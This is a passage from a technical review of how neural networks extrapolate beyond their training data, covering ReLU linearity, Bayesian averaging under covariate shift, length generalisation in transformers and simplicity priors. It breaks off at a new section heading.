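Under the posterior, the probability of an output y on a new input x is the total posterior probability of the functions that give that output. Since P(f|S) is just the prior restricted to fitting functions and rescaled,

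P(y | x, S) = P(S and f(x) = y) / P(S).

The numerator is the probability that a random network fits the training set and outputs y on x. If a random network's output on x is independent of its outputs on the training inputs, the ratio equals the prior probability of y, so training has no effect on the prediction.

If the outputs are jointly Gaussian and there is one noise-free training example, the variance of the output at x falls to 1 − ρ² times its prior value, where ρ is the prior correlation between the outputs at x and at the training input. With ρ = 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, and with ρ = 0.1, 99% remains.

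The output at an input far from the data can still be strongly correlated with the outputs at the training inputs. The earlier linear model had two Gaussian weights and one training example, with input (2,1) and target 1. The input (200,100) is far away, but all weights that fit the training example give an output of 100 there. The input (1,−2) is much closer, yet its output has mean 0 and variance 5 before and after training.

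### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A ReLU unit's output has one bend, where its total input crosses zero. A network with finitely many units therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its output is a linear function plus a constant. A ray from the origin crosses finitely many boundaries between regions, and beyond the last one the output changes linearly with distance along the ray.

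This is true for every setting of the weights, so no training method can change it. Over the entire number line, the prior gives zero probability to x² and every other function that keeps curving.

The argument doesn't establish how far out the straight line begins. Xu and colleagues proved how quickly the slope approaches a constant for networks with one hidden layer trained with squared error. They assume infinite width and infinitely small training steps, under which training behaves like fitting a linear model with fixed features. Along the ray from the origin in direction v, the network's slope between the point tv and any point further out is within ε of a constant once t reaches a fixed multiple of 1/ε. Going ten times as far out therefore makes the bound on this difference ten times smaller.

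The multiple depends on the data and the direction, so the theorem alone doesn't give a distance for a particular network. In experiments, Xu and colleagues fitted straight lines to the predictions of finite networks just outside the training range. The R² was always above 0.99, and the predictions stayed nearly linear across different depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. The networks extrapolated badly when the target was quadratic, a sum of cosines or a sum of square roots. They did well on linear targets and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

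Even a linear target needs the right training data. Consider the model

f(x) = a max(x, 0) + b max(−x, 0),

trained on the target 3x at x = 1 and x = 2. Training sets a to 3. But b has no effect on either training output, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its starting value. At x = −1 the model outputs b, when the right answer is −3. The posterior has the same problem if a and b have independent priors, because b keeps its prior distribution. The function 3x has a short description and the model can express it, but nothing in this prior favours it over the other ways of continuing to the left.

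A single example at x = −1 would determine b. For d inputs, Xu and colleagues prove that 2d well-chosen examples, one in each direction along d perpendicular axes, are enough for their infinitely wide network to learn a linear target everywhere. More generally, the network converges to the target as the number of examples grows if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, extrapolation error was much larger.

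### Other activation functions and built-in operations

Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 64 hidden units to output x² for inputs from −3 to 3, and all of them fitted this range closely. A ReLU network that keeps its slope of about 6 from near x = 3 predicts about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. The network with sigmoid units, which level off on both sides, flattened out at around 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The GELU network continued in nearly straight lines and output about 1,100 at x = 200, where the right answer is 40,000.

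Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolate well when the activation function resembles the target function. Tanh networks can extrapolate a tanh function if the training range is wide enough. Two-layer networks with a squaring activation function can extrapolate quadratics, but four-layer ones fail because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree.

Another option is to build the difficult operation into the architecture. To find shortest paths in a network of roads, a standard algorithm repeatedly updates each junction's distance from the start:

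new distance to u = the minimum, over neighbours v, of (distance to v + length of the road from v to u).

A graph neural network applies the same small network to every pair of neighbours and then combines the results. Suppose the task is to find the length of the shortest route between two places. If the graph network combines the results by taking the minimum, the small network only has to learn addition, which is linear. If it adds them up instead, the small network has to help reproduce the minimum, which is nonlinear. Xu and colleagues found that the version with the minimum extrapolated much better, including to unfamiliar road lengths. The same idea worked for predicting the motion of objects under gravity when they supplied the inverse-square term as an input. In both cases, the designer already knew which operation the task needed.

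### The same fit with two continuations

Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, show how much extrapolation depends on the form of the input. They trained two tanh networks, each with five hidden layers of 256 units, to compute sin(x) on the interval from −π to π, then tested them from π to 3π. One network received x and the other received the pair (sin x, cos x). They measured error as the average absolute error divided by the average absolute value of the target, so answering 0 everywhere would give an error of 100%.

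| Input to the network | Error from −π to π | Error from π to 3π |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| (sin x, cos x) | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With x as its input, the network fits one cycle of the wave and then levels off, because tanh units flatten out. With the pair as its input, the network receives the same numbers for x = 2π + 0.5 as for x = 0.5, so no test input falls outside the training range. This is an easy case, because the first number in the pair is already the correct output.

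Changing the input also changes the parameter-to-function map. Every function of (sin x, cos x) repeats after 2π, so the prior now gives zero probability to functions that do not. This helps only if the target really repeats. The polynomial

x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!

is within 0.007 of sin(x) everywhere from −π to π, but at 3π it is about 796, while sin(x) is 0. If the polynomial were the right continuation, the network with the repeating input would have an error of 99.8%.

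With noisy data, no test inside the training interval can reliably choose between such candidates. Aguilar and colleagues prove that any method of choosing is right with probability at most Φ(√n ε/(2σ)) for at least one of the candidates. Here ε is the root-mean-square difference between the candidates on the interval, n is the number of examples, σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0015, so with 1,000 examples and σ = 0.1 the limit is about 59%. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, is subject to the same limit.

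The data in the sine experiment had no noise, so in principle they were enough to distinguish the two functions. But the network that received x did about equally badly whichever function it was trained on, and its predictions outside the training range matched neither.

Transforming the inputs doesn't always enable a neural network to extrapolate. Aguilar and colleagues also trained models on x² from 1 to 2 and tested them from 2 to 10, using logarithms of both the input and the output. The logarithms have a straight-line relationship, and ordinary linear regression had an error of 3.2%, while a neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3%. Unlike the sine and cosine, logarithms don't bring the test inputs back into the training range, so the model must still extend the line correctly beyond that range.

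### Drift towards a constant answer

For networks with image or text inputs, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that predictions tended instead to approach a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was close to the single prediction that gives the lowest average loss on the training data when the input is ignored. For squared error that prediction is the average training label, and for cross-entropy it is the frequency of each class in the training data.

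The pattern appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions, in convolutional networks and a transformer. The team measured how unusual a set of inputs was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The more easily the classifier told the two sets apart, the closer the main network's predictions usually were to the constant. With one of the losses, the network predicted both a mean and a standard deviation. The standard deviation rose on unusual inputs, so the network was not just producing smaller numbers.

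Kang and colleagues explain the drift in two steps:

1. Trained weight matrices respond strongly to only a few directions, which the signals from familiar inputs tend to follow. Signals from unusual inputs follow them less closely and shrink as they pass through the later layers.
2. The constant bias terms then determine most of the output. In the trained networks that the team examined, the bias terms alone gave an output close to the best constant.

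Measurements on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks support both steps of the explanation, but the theory covers only part of it. The theory applies to deep, wide ReLU networks trained with infinitely small steps, whose weight matrices approach rank one. If the signal in any layer has little component along one particular direction, the final output is small. Kang and colleagues do not prove that this happens for unusual inputs. They do show that a bias term in the last layer is proportional to the sum of the labels, +1 or −1, of the training examples nearest the decision boundary. The bias therefore approximates the best constant prediction only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

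Some unfamiliar inputs do not move predictions towards the constant. Images deliberately altered to fool an MNIST classifier produced larger signals and predictions further from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions drifted towards the constant if the photographs were blurred, but rose if random pixels were replaced with noise. The team suggests that the network may have treated rough texture as wrinkles.

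The evidence from text is also weaker than it looks. For Amazon reviews, the team kept only the unusual reviews that the network had misclassified, to amplify the shift. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the average prediction closer to the constant.

The best constant prediction depends on the loss, so a designer can choose a loss that makes this prediction safer. In one task with ten classes, a right label earned 1 point, a wrong label lost 4, and declining to answer earned 0. For a network trained to predict these scores, the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining. The network declined more often as the images became more unusual, while an ordinary classifier almost never declined.

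Some networks drift towards a constant, while others continue along a sloping line. To explain the difference, Rocha and colleagues point to bounded outputs, normalisation and the large number of input dimensions. Bounded outputs and normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because a bounded probability can approach 1 instead of the class frequency, and Kang and colleagues saw similar changes in the signals of networks without normalisation.

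Whether a network becomes more or less confident as inputs move away from the training data also depends on how the inputs change. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying every pixel by 5 multiplies the output by 5. If a two-class network's output rises from 2 to 10, its confidence rises from 88% to 99.995%. Rotating an image or adding noise changes the input's direction as well as its size, so the network's signals can shrink instead.

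### When several networks agree

A common way to check a prediction is to train several networks from different random initialisations and see whether they agree. If SGD approximately samples the posterior, their disagreement measures the posterior uncertainty in the prediction. But networks with the same architecture can all make the same error, which this check would not detect.

Rocha and colleagues tested an ensemble of six networks on the function sin(x² + y²). The 1,200 training points lay in a quarter of a ring, between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test points lay between 2.2 and 4 units from it. On two groups of test points, the ensemble's errors were 4.43 and 4.21, although the function's values always lie between −1 and 1. The networks' disagreement was only 0.23 and 0.24 times the error.

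The second target was one over the squared distance from the origin. At new distances, the ordinary ensemble's error was 2.42, and the ratio of disagreement among its networks to error was 0.09. Rocha and colleagues attribute the agreement to the ReLU units, which made all the networks continue in a similar direction. An ensemble designed to depend only on distance from the origin was accurate at new angles, with an error of 0.046, but its error at new distances was 4.88, higher than the ordinary ensemble's.

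Distance from the training data was not a reliable warning either. The two groups of test points in the sine experiment differed in whether the right answer also occurred within the training range. It did for 56.3% of the points, because the sine repeats. For example, a point with x² + y² = 8 has the same answer as one with x² + y² = 8 − 2π, or about 1.7, which the training data cover. On average, these points were further from the training points than the rest, and the networks disagreed about them more. A search over formulas found the exact function and answered them correctly, but its permitted operations included the sine. Without the sine, the search returned a wrong formula.

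### When Bayesian averaging does worse

A more direct test of the Bayesian account is to sample the posterior over a real network's weights and test the sampled networks on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) did this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive but relatively accurate sampling method. The sampled networks' averaged predictions could be much better than those from standard training on ordinary test images, but they were surprisingly bad when the type of input changed.

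Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, compared Bayesian model averaging with standard training (SGD with a penalty on large weights). The Bayesian average beat standard training by over 5 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, but on heavily pixelated versions it scored 44%, compared with 69% for standard training.

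The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, so the weights attached to them in a fully connected network have no effect on the fit, as with the unused pixels in Scherlis and Belrose's digits. If the prior on these weights is independent of the other weights, their posterior equals their prior, and each network sampled from the posterior has random values for them. When noise brightens the corners of a test image, those random weights affect the output. In standard training, the penalty on weights pushes them to zero, so the network ignores the corners.

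Averaging many networks doesn't remove the problem. In a linear model, the random contributions cancel, and the average prediction equals that of the penalised solution. They don't cancel after a ReLU, because its output is never negative. If a unit's total input is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 5, its average output is about 2 rather than 0.

The same thing happens whenever the training inputs do not vary in some direction. For example, if two pixels always have equal values, the data can constrain only the sum of their weights, not the difference. Izmailov and colleagues confirmed that the sampled weights followed the prior along directions in which MNIST images barely vary. Noise along those directions harmed the Bayesian average but not standard training, while noise along the directions of greatest variation affected both about equally. A prior with little spread in the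 low-variation directions made the average much more robust, though it still did worse than standard training on some corruptions.

The result is compatible with the claim that SGD approximately samples the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues point out that without a penalty, SGD leaves the unused weights at their initial values, which are random draws much like those in the posterior samples. The linear model trained on (2,1) behaved the same way on the input (1,−2). In this respect the penalty accounts for the difference. The result also shows that a posterior can predict held-out images very well and still be unreliable on corrupted ones, so a good match on a test set is weak evidence about other inputs.

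The measured gaps may also depend on how well the sampler explored the posterior. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) found that accuracy on some corruptions of CIFAR-10 differed by up to 8% between separate sampling runs, well above the variation within a run. The argument about black pixels does not depend on the sampler, because it relies only on the prior and the data.

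## New combinations and longer sequences

An input can combine familiar parts in a new way or be longer than any training example. A network may have seen red circles and small circles but never a small red circle, or sums of ten-digit numbers but never of twenty-digit ones. Many rules fit the training examples, and which one is simplest for a network depends on its architecture, so the network may not learn the rule that people usually expect to carry over to these cases.

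### Four corners of a cube

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one to draw circles from a description with three attributes: a light or dark background, a blue or red circle, and a large or small size. The training set covered four of the eight possible combinations, a base combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute, with 50,000 images for each. The model still produced good images for the other four combinations, which differ from the base in two or three attributes.

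To study why, the team treated the three bits as coordinates, making the eight combinations the corners of a cube. They trained a two-layer network to output its input unchanged (the identity map), using 100 points close to each of the four training corners. When well initialised and trained, the network also reproduced points near the other four corners.

Many functions besides the identity fit the four training corners. To compare them with the identity, Ge and colleagues trained more networks on the same kind of examples plus 400 from the other corners with altered answers. In 80 runs they moved the answers for each of these corners to a random place, and in 20 they moved them to a different corner. In a third set of runs they blended the identity with its opposite, which turns each coordinate x into 1 − x. They measured each network's complexity by the sum of its squared weights and biases.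 The networks that deviated from the identity consistently had larger sums than the network trained on the four corners alone.

The comparison is uneven because the deviating networks had to fit eight clusters of points, while the ordinary one had to fit only four. Extra constraints can change the weights regardless of the rule, as with the poisoned networks of Scherlis and Belrose. A fairer control is a network trained on correct answers at all eight corners, which is where the blended series starts.

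There is also a geometric reason to expect larger weights. The identity is the only function of the form "linear plus a constant" that has the right values at the four training corners. A network that deviates from it at the other corners has to bend somewhere in between, which usually takes larger weights. This makes the task easy, like the linear targets that Xu and colleagues' ReLU networks could extrapolate.

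Rescaling the weights also changes their sum of squares but not the function. For the earlier network that outputs abx, the sum is 2 at (a, b) = (1, 1) and about 10,000 at (100, 0.01).

More importantly, the team chose a simple target. Suppose small red circles, unlike all the others, should have a white outline. The training images would be the same, and the same bias towards simplicity would lead the model to omit the outline.

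### What the theory assumes

Ge and colleagues also analyse a learner that minimises

training loss + λR(β),

where β stands for the parameters, R measures their complexity (the sum of squares, for example), and λ sets how much complexity counts. They assume that among all parameters that fit the training distribution equally well, the true ones, β*, have the lowest R. The theorems therefore describe how quickly the learner finds the simplest fit, and the assumption supplies the claim that this fit is right.

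In the constant-gap regime, R is at least Δ higher for every wrong fit than for β*. With a suitable λ, the excess loss on the new distribution then falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. One part of the bound on this loss measures how well the training inputs determine the parameters that matter on the new inputs. The other part comes from the penalty and is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ quadruples it.

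In the vanishing-gap regime, wrong fits can be almost as simple as β*, but only if they are very close to it. A fit whose R exceeds that of β* by δ must lie within δ^τ of β*, where τ is at least 9. The bound then falls roughly as n^(−1 + 2/(3τ)), or n^(−0.93) for τ = 9.

The condition appears to rule out fits that form a continuous surface around β*, although Ge and colleagues intend this regime to cover them. With τ = 9, a fit at a distance of 10^(−9) from β* would need an R at least 0.1 higher than that of β*. Yet the theory requires R to be smooth, so nearby parameters have nearly equal complexity. For example, suppose R is the sum of squares, and the data fix w₁ = 1 but leave w₂ free. Then R is lowest at (1, 0) and only 0.01 higher at (1, 0.1). The condition would require these points to be within 10^(−18) of each other, but they are 0.1 apart.

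The constant-gap theorem requires each fit to be isolated, with the loss curving upwards in every direction around it. Ordinary ReLU networks also violate this, because their weights can be rescaled without changing the function. The theorems are therefore better read as a model of the idea than as an explanation of the diffusion experiment.

Marion and Wu (2026) report in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that the exact minimum of a diffusion model's training loss produces near copies of the training images. A model that draws new images has therefore not reached that minimum. Marion and Wu attribute this mainly to early stopping, since the time before a model starts to memorise grows in proportion to the size of its training set. If they are right, such a model does not learn the simplest function that fits its training data perfectly, at least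 for the combinations in its training set.

### The lowest-degree function

For functions of bits, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) made a more specific proposal about which fit a network learns. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, they found that when training leaves out part of the input space, several kinds of network learn something close to the lowest-degree function that fits the rest. If the bits are −1 and 1, every function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and its degree is the number of inputs in the longest product.

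Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and the network never sees the input (−1, −1). The function x₁ + x₂ − 1 has a lower degree and fits everything else:

| Input | x₁x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1), unseen | 1 | −3 |

Abbe and colleagues prove the result for networks with random, fixed hidden units, where only the last layer is trained, starting from zero. In a random unit with d inputs, the squared coefficient of a product of k inputs is typically about d^(−k). Longer products therefore have smaller coefficients and need larger last-layer weights. Gradient descent from zero keeps these weights small, so it fits the training data with shorter products where it can. The proof requires a target that depends on only a few of many inputs, and an activation function that meets certain conditions. The bias toward shorter products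 is weaker for ReLU.

This preference is already present in the prior over functions. With only the last layer in training and squared error, gradient descent from zero gives the posterior mean, as in the earlier linear model. Suppose the prior gives each coefficient an independent Gaussian distribution with variance exactly d^(−k). In the example, the posterior mean is then

(1 − α)(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + αx₁x₂, with α = (2d + 1)/(d + 1)².

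With two inputs, α is 0.56 and the prediction at (−1, −1) is about −0.8. With 15 inputs, 13 of them irrelevant, α is 0.12 and the prediction is −2.5. With 100 inputs, the prediction is −2.9. So irrelevant inputs strengthen the preference for low degree and move the prediction further from the right answer, 1.

In experiments with 15 bits, a transformer learned functions very close to the lowest-degree fit when every position could attend to every other. MLPs with four hidden layers kept part of the higher-degree product, and large learning rates could increase that part. When Abbe and colleagues let each position in the transformer attend only to itself and earlier ones, and removed the position markers, the result depended on where the relevant bits were. With bits numbered from 0, the product kept a coefficient of 0.55 when the target was x₀x₁ and x₀ was fixed at 1 in training. The coefficient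 was zero when the target was x₂x₈ and x₈ was fixed.

A preference for low-degree functions can lead to very large errors on parity, which in this notation is the product of all the bits. Suppose a network trains only on strings with at most r entries equal to −1. A function of degree r or less fits all of them, so the lowest-degree fit cannot be the full parity function if there are more than r bits. For 15 bits and r = 10, Abbe and colleagues' theorem implies that the lowest-degree fit has an average squared error of more than a million, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs 0.

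### Longer sequences and short programs

A transformer can apply the same weights to sequences of different lengths, so in principle it can extend a rule to sequences longer than those it was trained on. Whether it does varies greatly by task. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed an explanation based on RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, also forbids most arithmetic on positions, so a program can refer to the next or previous position but cannot calculate the middle of a sequence.

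They conjecture that a transformer that has learned its training distribution well is likely to extend to longer sequences under three conditions:

1. A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
2. A simple RASP-L program solves the task.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer sequences.

Copying a string illustrates the second condition. If no symbol repeats, a program can find the symbol it has just written in the original string and write the one that follows, but if symbols repeat, it finds several matches and needs exact positions, which RASP-L cannot calculate.

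The results matched the conjecture. Transformers trained to copy up to 40 distinct symbols copied 50 perfectly, and those trained on counting sequences of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect at 100. Transformers also generalised to longer inputs on sorting and finding the most frequent symbol, but not on addition, parity or copying with repeated symbols. On addition and parity, accuracy was no better than chance once inputs were at least five symbols longer than any in training. The low sensitivity of transformers would also predict trouble with parity, but not with copying.

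Changing the format of a task gave a stronger test of the conjecture. For parity, Zhou and colleagues labelled the positions and had the transformer write down the running answer after each 1. Each step then has a short RASP-L program, and all runs trained on up to 40 bits were perfectly accurate at 50. For finding the most frequent symbol, they added intermediate steps that look natural to a person but have no short RASP-L program. These steps made the results worse, as the conjecture predicts.

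Zhou and colleagues also found a case where the lowest-degree rule predicts the wrong result. The target outputs 1 only if all 20 input bits are 1, and the last five bits were always 1 in training. The lowest-degree fit ignores those five bits, but a trained transformer was right on every test input, including those with a 0 among the last five. Searching the whole input for a 0 takes one line of RASP-L, and ignoring the last five bits would make the program more complicated. They report that MLPs do not behave this way.

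Abbe and colleagues reply that such exceptions arise when nearly all the inputs matter. On a four-bit parity task with one bit fixed and no other inputs, their transformer almost recovered the full parity. When they added a few irrelevant bits, it learned the lowest-degree fit instead. The lowest-degree fit may therefore be a good prediction of what a transformer learns when only a few of many inputs matter, though the two teams also used different kinds of transformer.

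The RASP-L conjecture has weaknesses. Finding the shortest program for a task is probably intractable, so failing to find a short one is only weak evidence that none exists. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short program may still be hard to learn, because a large random transformer mixes many computations chaotically. Zhou and colleagues also tested only trained transformers, so their experiments cannot separate the prior from the effects of training.

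### From a conjecture to a theorem

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, formalised this idea using C-RASP, a language whose programs are built from counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the totals. No C-RASP program computes parity, even with the limited positional information that Huang and colleagues allow.

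Their theorem concerns an idealised learner. For each n, it chooses a transformer that matches the target on every input up to length n/2 and has a near-minimal complexity penalty. The penalty covers properties such as the number of layers, numerical precision, weight size and attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then for all large enough n the chosen transformer matches the target on every input up to length n.

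The proof works by elimination. A limit on the penalty leaves finitely many algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length. Because there are finitely many, training inputs up to some finite length are enough to leave only correct algorithms. This resembles conditioning a prior on the data, except that a hard limit on complexity replaces the prior.

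A similar argument shows why the theorem does not apply to copying arbitrary strings. In the class of transformers it covers, the second half of an input of length 2N can depend on the first half only through about log N bits of information, but copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs up to length 50 and tested them up to length 150 on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The transformers generalised to longer strings on the 13 languages that have a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. The team chose the training settings using performance on strings up to about length 100, so only results on longer strings are an independent test. LSTMs do well on all kinds of languages in this set, so the data alone do not explain the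 four failures. Architecture matters among transformers too. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on copying, parity and addition from transformers that can repeat their layers more often on harder problems.

More recent tests support the connection with C-RASP. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) gives an efficient way to decide whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In its experiments, transformers generalised reliably to much longer strings on languages that have a program, while their accuracy on the others collapsed just beyond the training length.

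The theorem by Huang and colleagues does not specify how long the training strings need to be. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that guarantees of this type assume an idealised learner and describe what happens as training lengths keep increasing. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) calculates a sufficient training length for a simple class of C-RASP programs. This length grows as a power of the program's numerical precision, with an exponent that increases with the number of attention heads.

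No algorithm can compute the required length for C-RASP as a whole. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account available but points out a resulting paradox. C-RASP can express every member of a family of parity variants, PARITY_k, so the theory predicts that transformers will generalise to longer inputs on all of them. Without a bound on training length, that prediction could be true but would not help predict what happens after a realistic amount of training.

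### Linear and hierarchical grammar rules

English questions can be used to test which of two plausible rules a network has learned. To turn "The dog will sleep" into a question, a speaker moves "will" to the front. A linear rule would move the first auxiliary verb, and a hierarchical rule would move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules produce the same question from this sentence, but not from "The dog that can bark will sleep". The linear rule gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?", and the hierarchical rule gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?"

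McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?*, trained networks on examples that fit both a hierarchical rule, based on grammatical structure, and a linear rule, based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules give different answers. Every architectural feature they varied affected how the networks generalised. Even LSTMs and GRUs, two similar types of recurrent network, generalised differently. Only networks built around the sentence's grammatical tree were consistently biased towards the hierarchical rule across tasks.

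Transformers have no such tree, but *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja et al., 2024) found that they can still learn the hierarchical rule. Transformers trained as language models, which predict every word in the sequence, did so consistently, while those trained only to produce the output sentence often did not. The preference therefore depends on the training objective as well as the architecture. Ahuja and colleagues also pruned trained language models and found smaller networks inside them, some following the hierarchical rule and others the linear rule, so the linear rule had not disappeared.

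Their Bayesian explanation compares grammars by posterior probability, which is higher for a grammar that has a short description and gives high probability to the training sentences. Suppose a hierarchical grammar takes 600 bits to write down, and a looser linear one takes 400 but also allows many sentences that never occur, so that it needs one more bit to encode each training sentence. The hierarchical grammar then has the higher posterior probability only once there are more than 200 training sentences.

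Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers were more likely to generalise hierarchically when a hierarchical grammar was the simplest explanation, in this sense, of their training data. The effect of the training objective fits this account, because predicting only the output requires less modelling of how the input sentences are built. But the calculation uses a prior over written grammars, not over the functions of a transformer with random parameters. The correlation therefore does not show whether hierarchical rules also take up more of a transformer's parameter space.

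## When a preference for simple functions helps and when it misleads

In many of the experiments so far, researchers chose a simple function as the right answer. Nobody chooses the right answer for real tasks, so a preference for simple functions helps only where the right answer happens to be simple for the network.

### Are real datasets simple?

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that real data tend to have low complexity and that neural networks favour low-complexity functions. The no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible labellings, almost none of which can be compressed. Fewer than one string in 10^29 can be compressed by at least 100 bits.

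To check whether real labels are different, the team used trained classifiers as compressors. If a classifier gives the right label a probability of p, a standard code can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. Anyone who has the images can recover the labels from these codes and a description of the classifier. Storing the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images directly takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits. The compressed classifier and codes together took far fewer, and the same was true for most of the tabular datasets the team tried.

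Zhang and colleagues' networks fitted random labels perfectly, so once such a network has been described, encoding the labels would take almost no extra space. But random labels are almost certainly incompressible, so describing the network must take nearly all of the 166,000 bits.

Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a network's preference suits data the network was not designed for. They turned rows of tables, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images with one pixel for each column. Neighbouring pixels in these images are unrelated, which should handicap a convolutional network. The networks still predicted well, and a guaranteed upper limit on their error, based only on their compressed size, was close to their actual test error.

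Goldblum and colleagues' evidence from language models is more mixed. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that need longer formulas, but it had already been trained on a vast amount of human text. GPT-2 models with random weights also favoured simple ten-bit sequences, but the measure of complexity was the length of the shortest block that generates the sequence by repetition, so this result shows only that untrained models tend to repeat themselves. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers cannot carry out many short algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation on each input.

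The compression results are good evidence that many real labels have patterns that networks can find. However, people usually collect a dataset because they expect they can predict something from it, so these datasets are not a random sample of problems. The guarantees also apply only to fresh examples from the same source as the training data.

### Simple in which language?

The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg is sceptical of attempts to justify a general preference for simplicity. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) argues that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, and that no prior is justified in itself. Calling a prior "simple" doesn't justify it, because every prior favours short descriptions in some language. If each function f is given a codeword of about log₂(1/P(f)) bits, more probable functions have shorter descriptions.

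The 7-bit problem shows how much the choice of language can matter. If we pick a random table R of 128 outputs and describe every other function by listing where it differs from R, then R has the shortest description and the constant functions need about 128 bits. Description lengths in two languages can differ by up to a fixed number of bits, which here is the number needed to describe R. That is also about 128, as long as the whole table for any function in the problem.

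Most people would rather describe functions in a more natural language than by comparing them with R, but their reason would be an inductive bias of the kind that simplicity was supposed to justify.

Solomonoff induction is meant to avoid such choices by including every possible program. It predicts the next item in a sequence by taking a weighted average of all the programs' predictions, in which each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. Its predictions eventually become correct on any sequence that a computer can generate. Sterkenburg attributes this to every program getting some weight, and sees no clear role for the extra weight on shorter programs.

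Solomonoff induction is not computable, so no computer can run it. Every computable predictor does badly on some sequence that follows a computable rule. One such sequence is built by repeatedly computing the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and adding the less likely bit. The predictor then never gives the correct bit a probability above one half. Trained networks are computable, so such sequences exist for them too.

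Sterkenburg discusses the 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues, which compares a network's prior with Solomonoff induction. He accepts that a match between that prior, a common compression algorithm and real data could be significant. But he thinks relating it to a universal prior explains nothing further, and that researchers should ask which kinds of data the network's assumptions suit.

This undermines any argument that a network's answer on an unfamiliar input is probably right because it is simple. The measurements by Goldblum and colleagues are unaffected, because they come from compressing particular labels with particular networks.

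### The case for universal induction

In September 2026, Ebtekar and colleagues argued that the past success of simple functions does not justify preferring them, because learning which bias to use is itself a learning problem. However many problems a learner has already solved, any solution to the next one is still logically possible.

They give an example in arithmetic modulo 19, where numbers start again from 0 after 18. An unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Both x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit these values, but at input 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. Each belongs to a class of only 361 functions, so the guarantee for small classes gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

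They agree with Goldblum and colleagues that low complexity matters, but replace absolute simplicity with accessibility, which depends on the information a learner already has. For example, the text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone who has a copy needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to identify it. They therefore study a version of Solomonoff induction in which programs can look up all the learner's existing information.

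Its guarantee is relative to other predictors. If a mixture gives one predictor a weight of 2^(−20), the mixture's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. Ebtekar and colleagues prove a stronger result for their version. Apart from a constant, its loss exceeds any other predictor's by at most the information about the data that the other predictor's code contains and the learner lacks.

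This is a better defence of the bias than an appeal to past success, because it explains why a learner could hardly do better with the information it has. But it doesn't show that the predictions will be right. Like Bushnaq's error bound, the theorem assumes that the learner sees the correct answer after each prediction, and it concerns a method that nobody can run. Ebtekar and colleagues say the evidence that current AI systems resemble this method is preliminary.

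### Networks that ignore a useful feature

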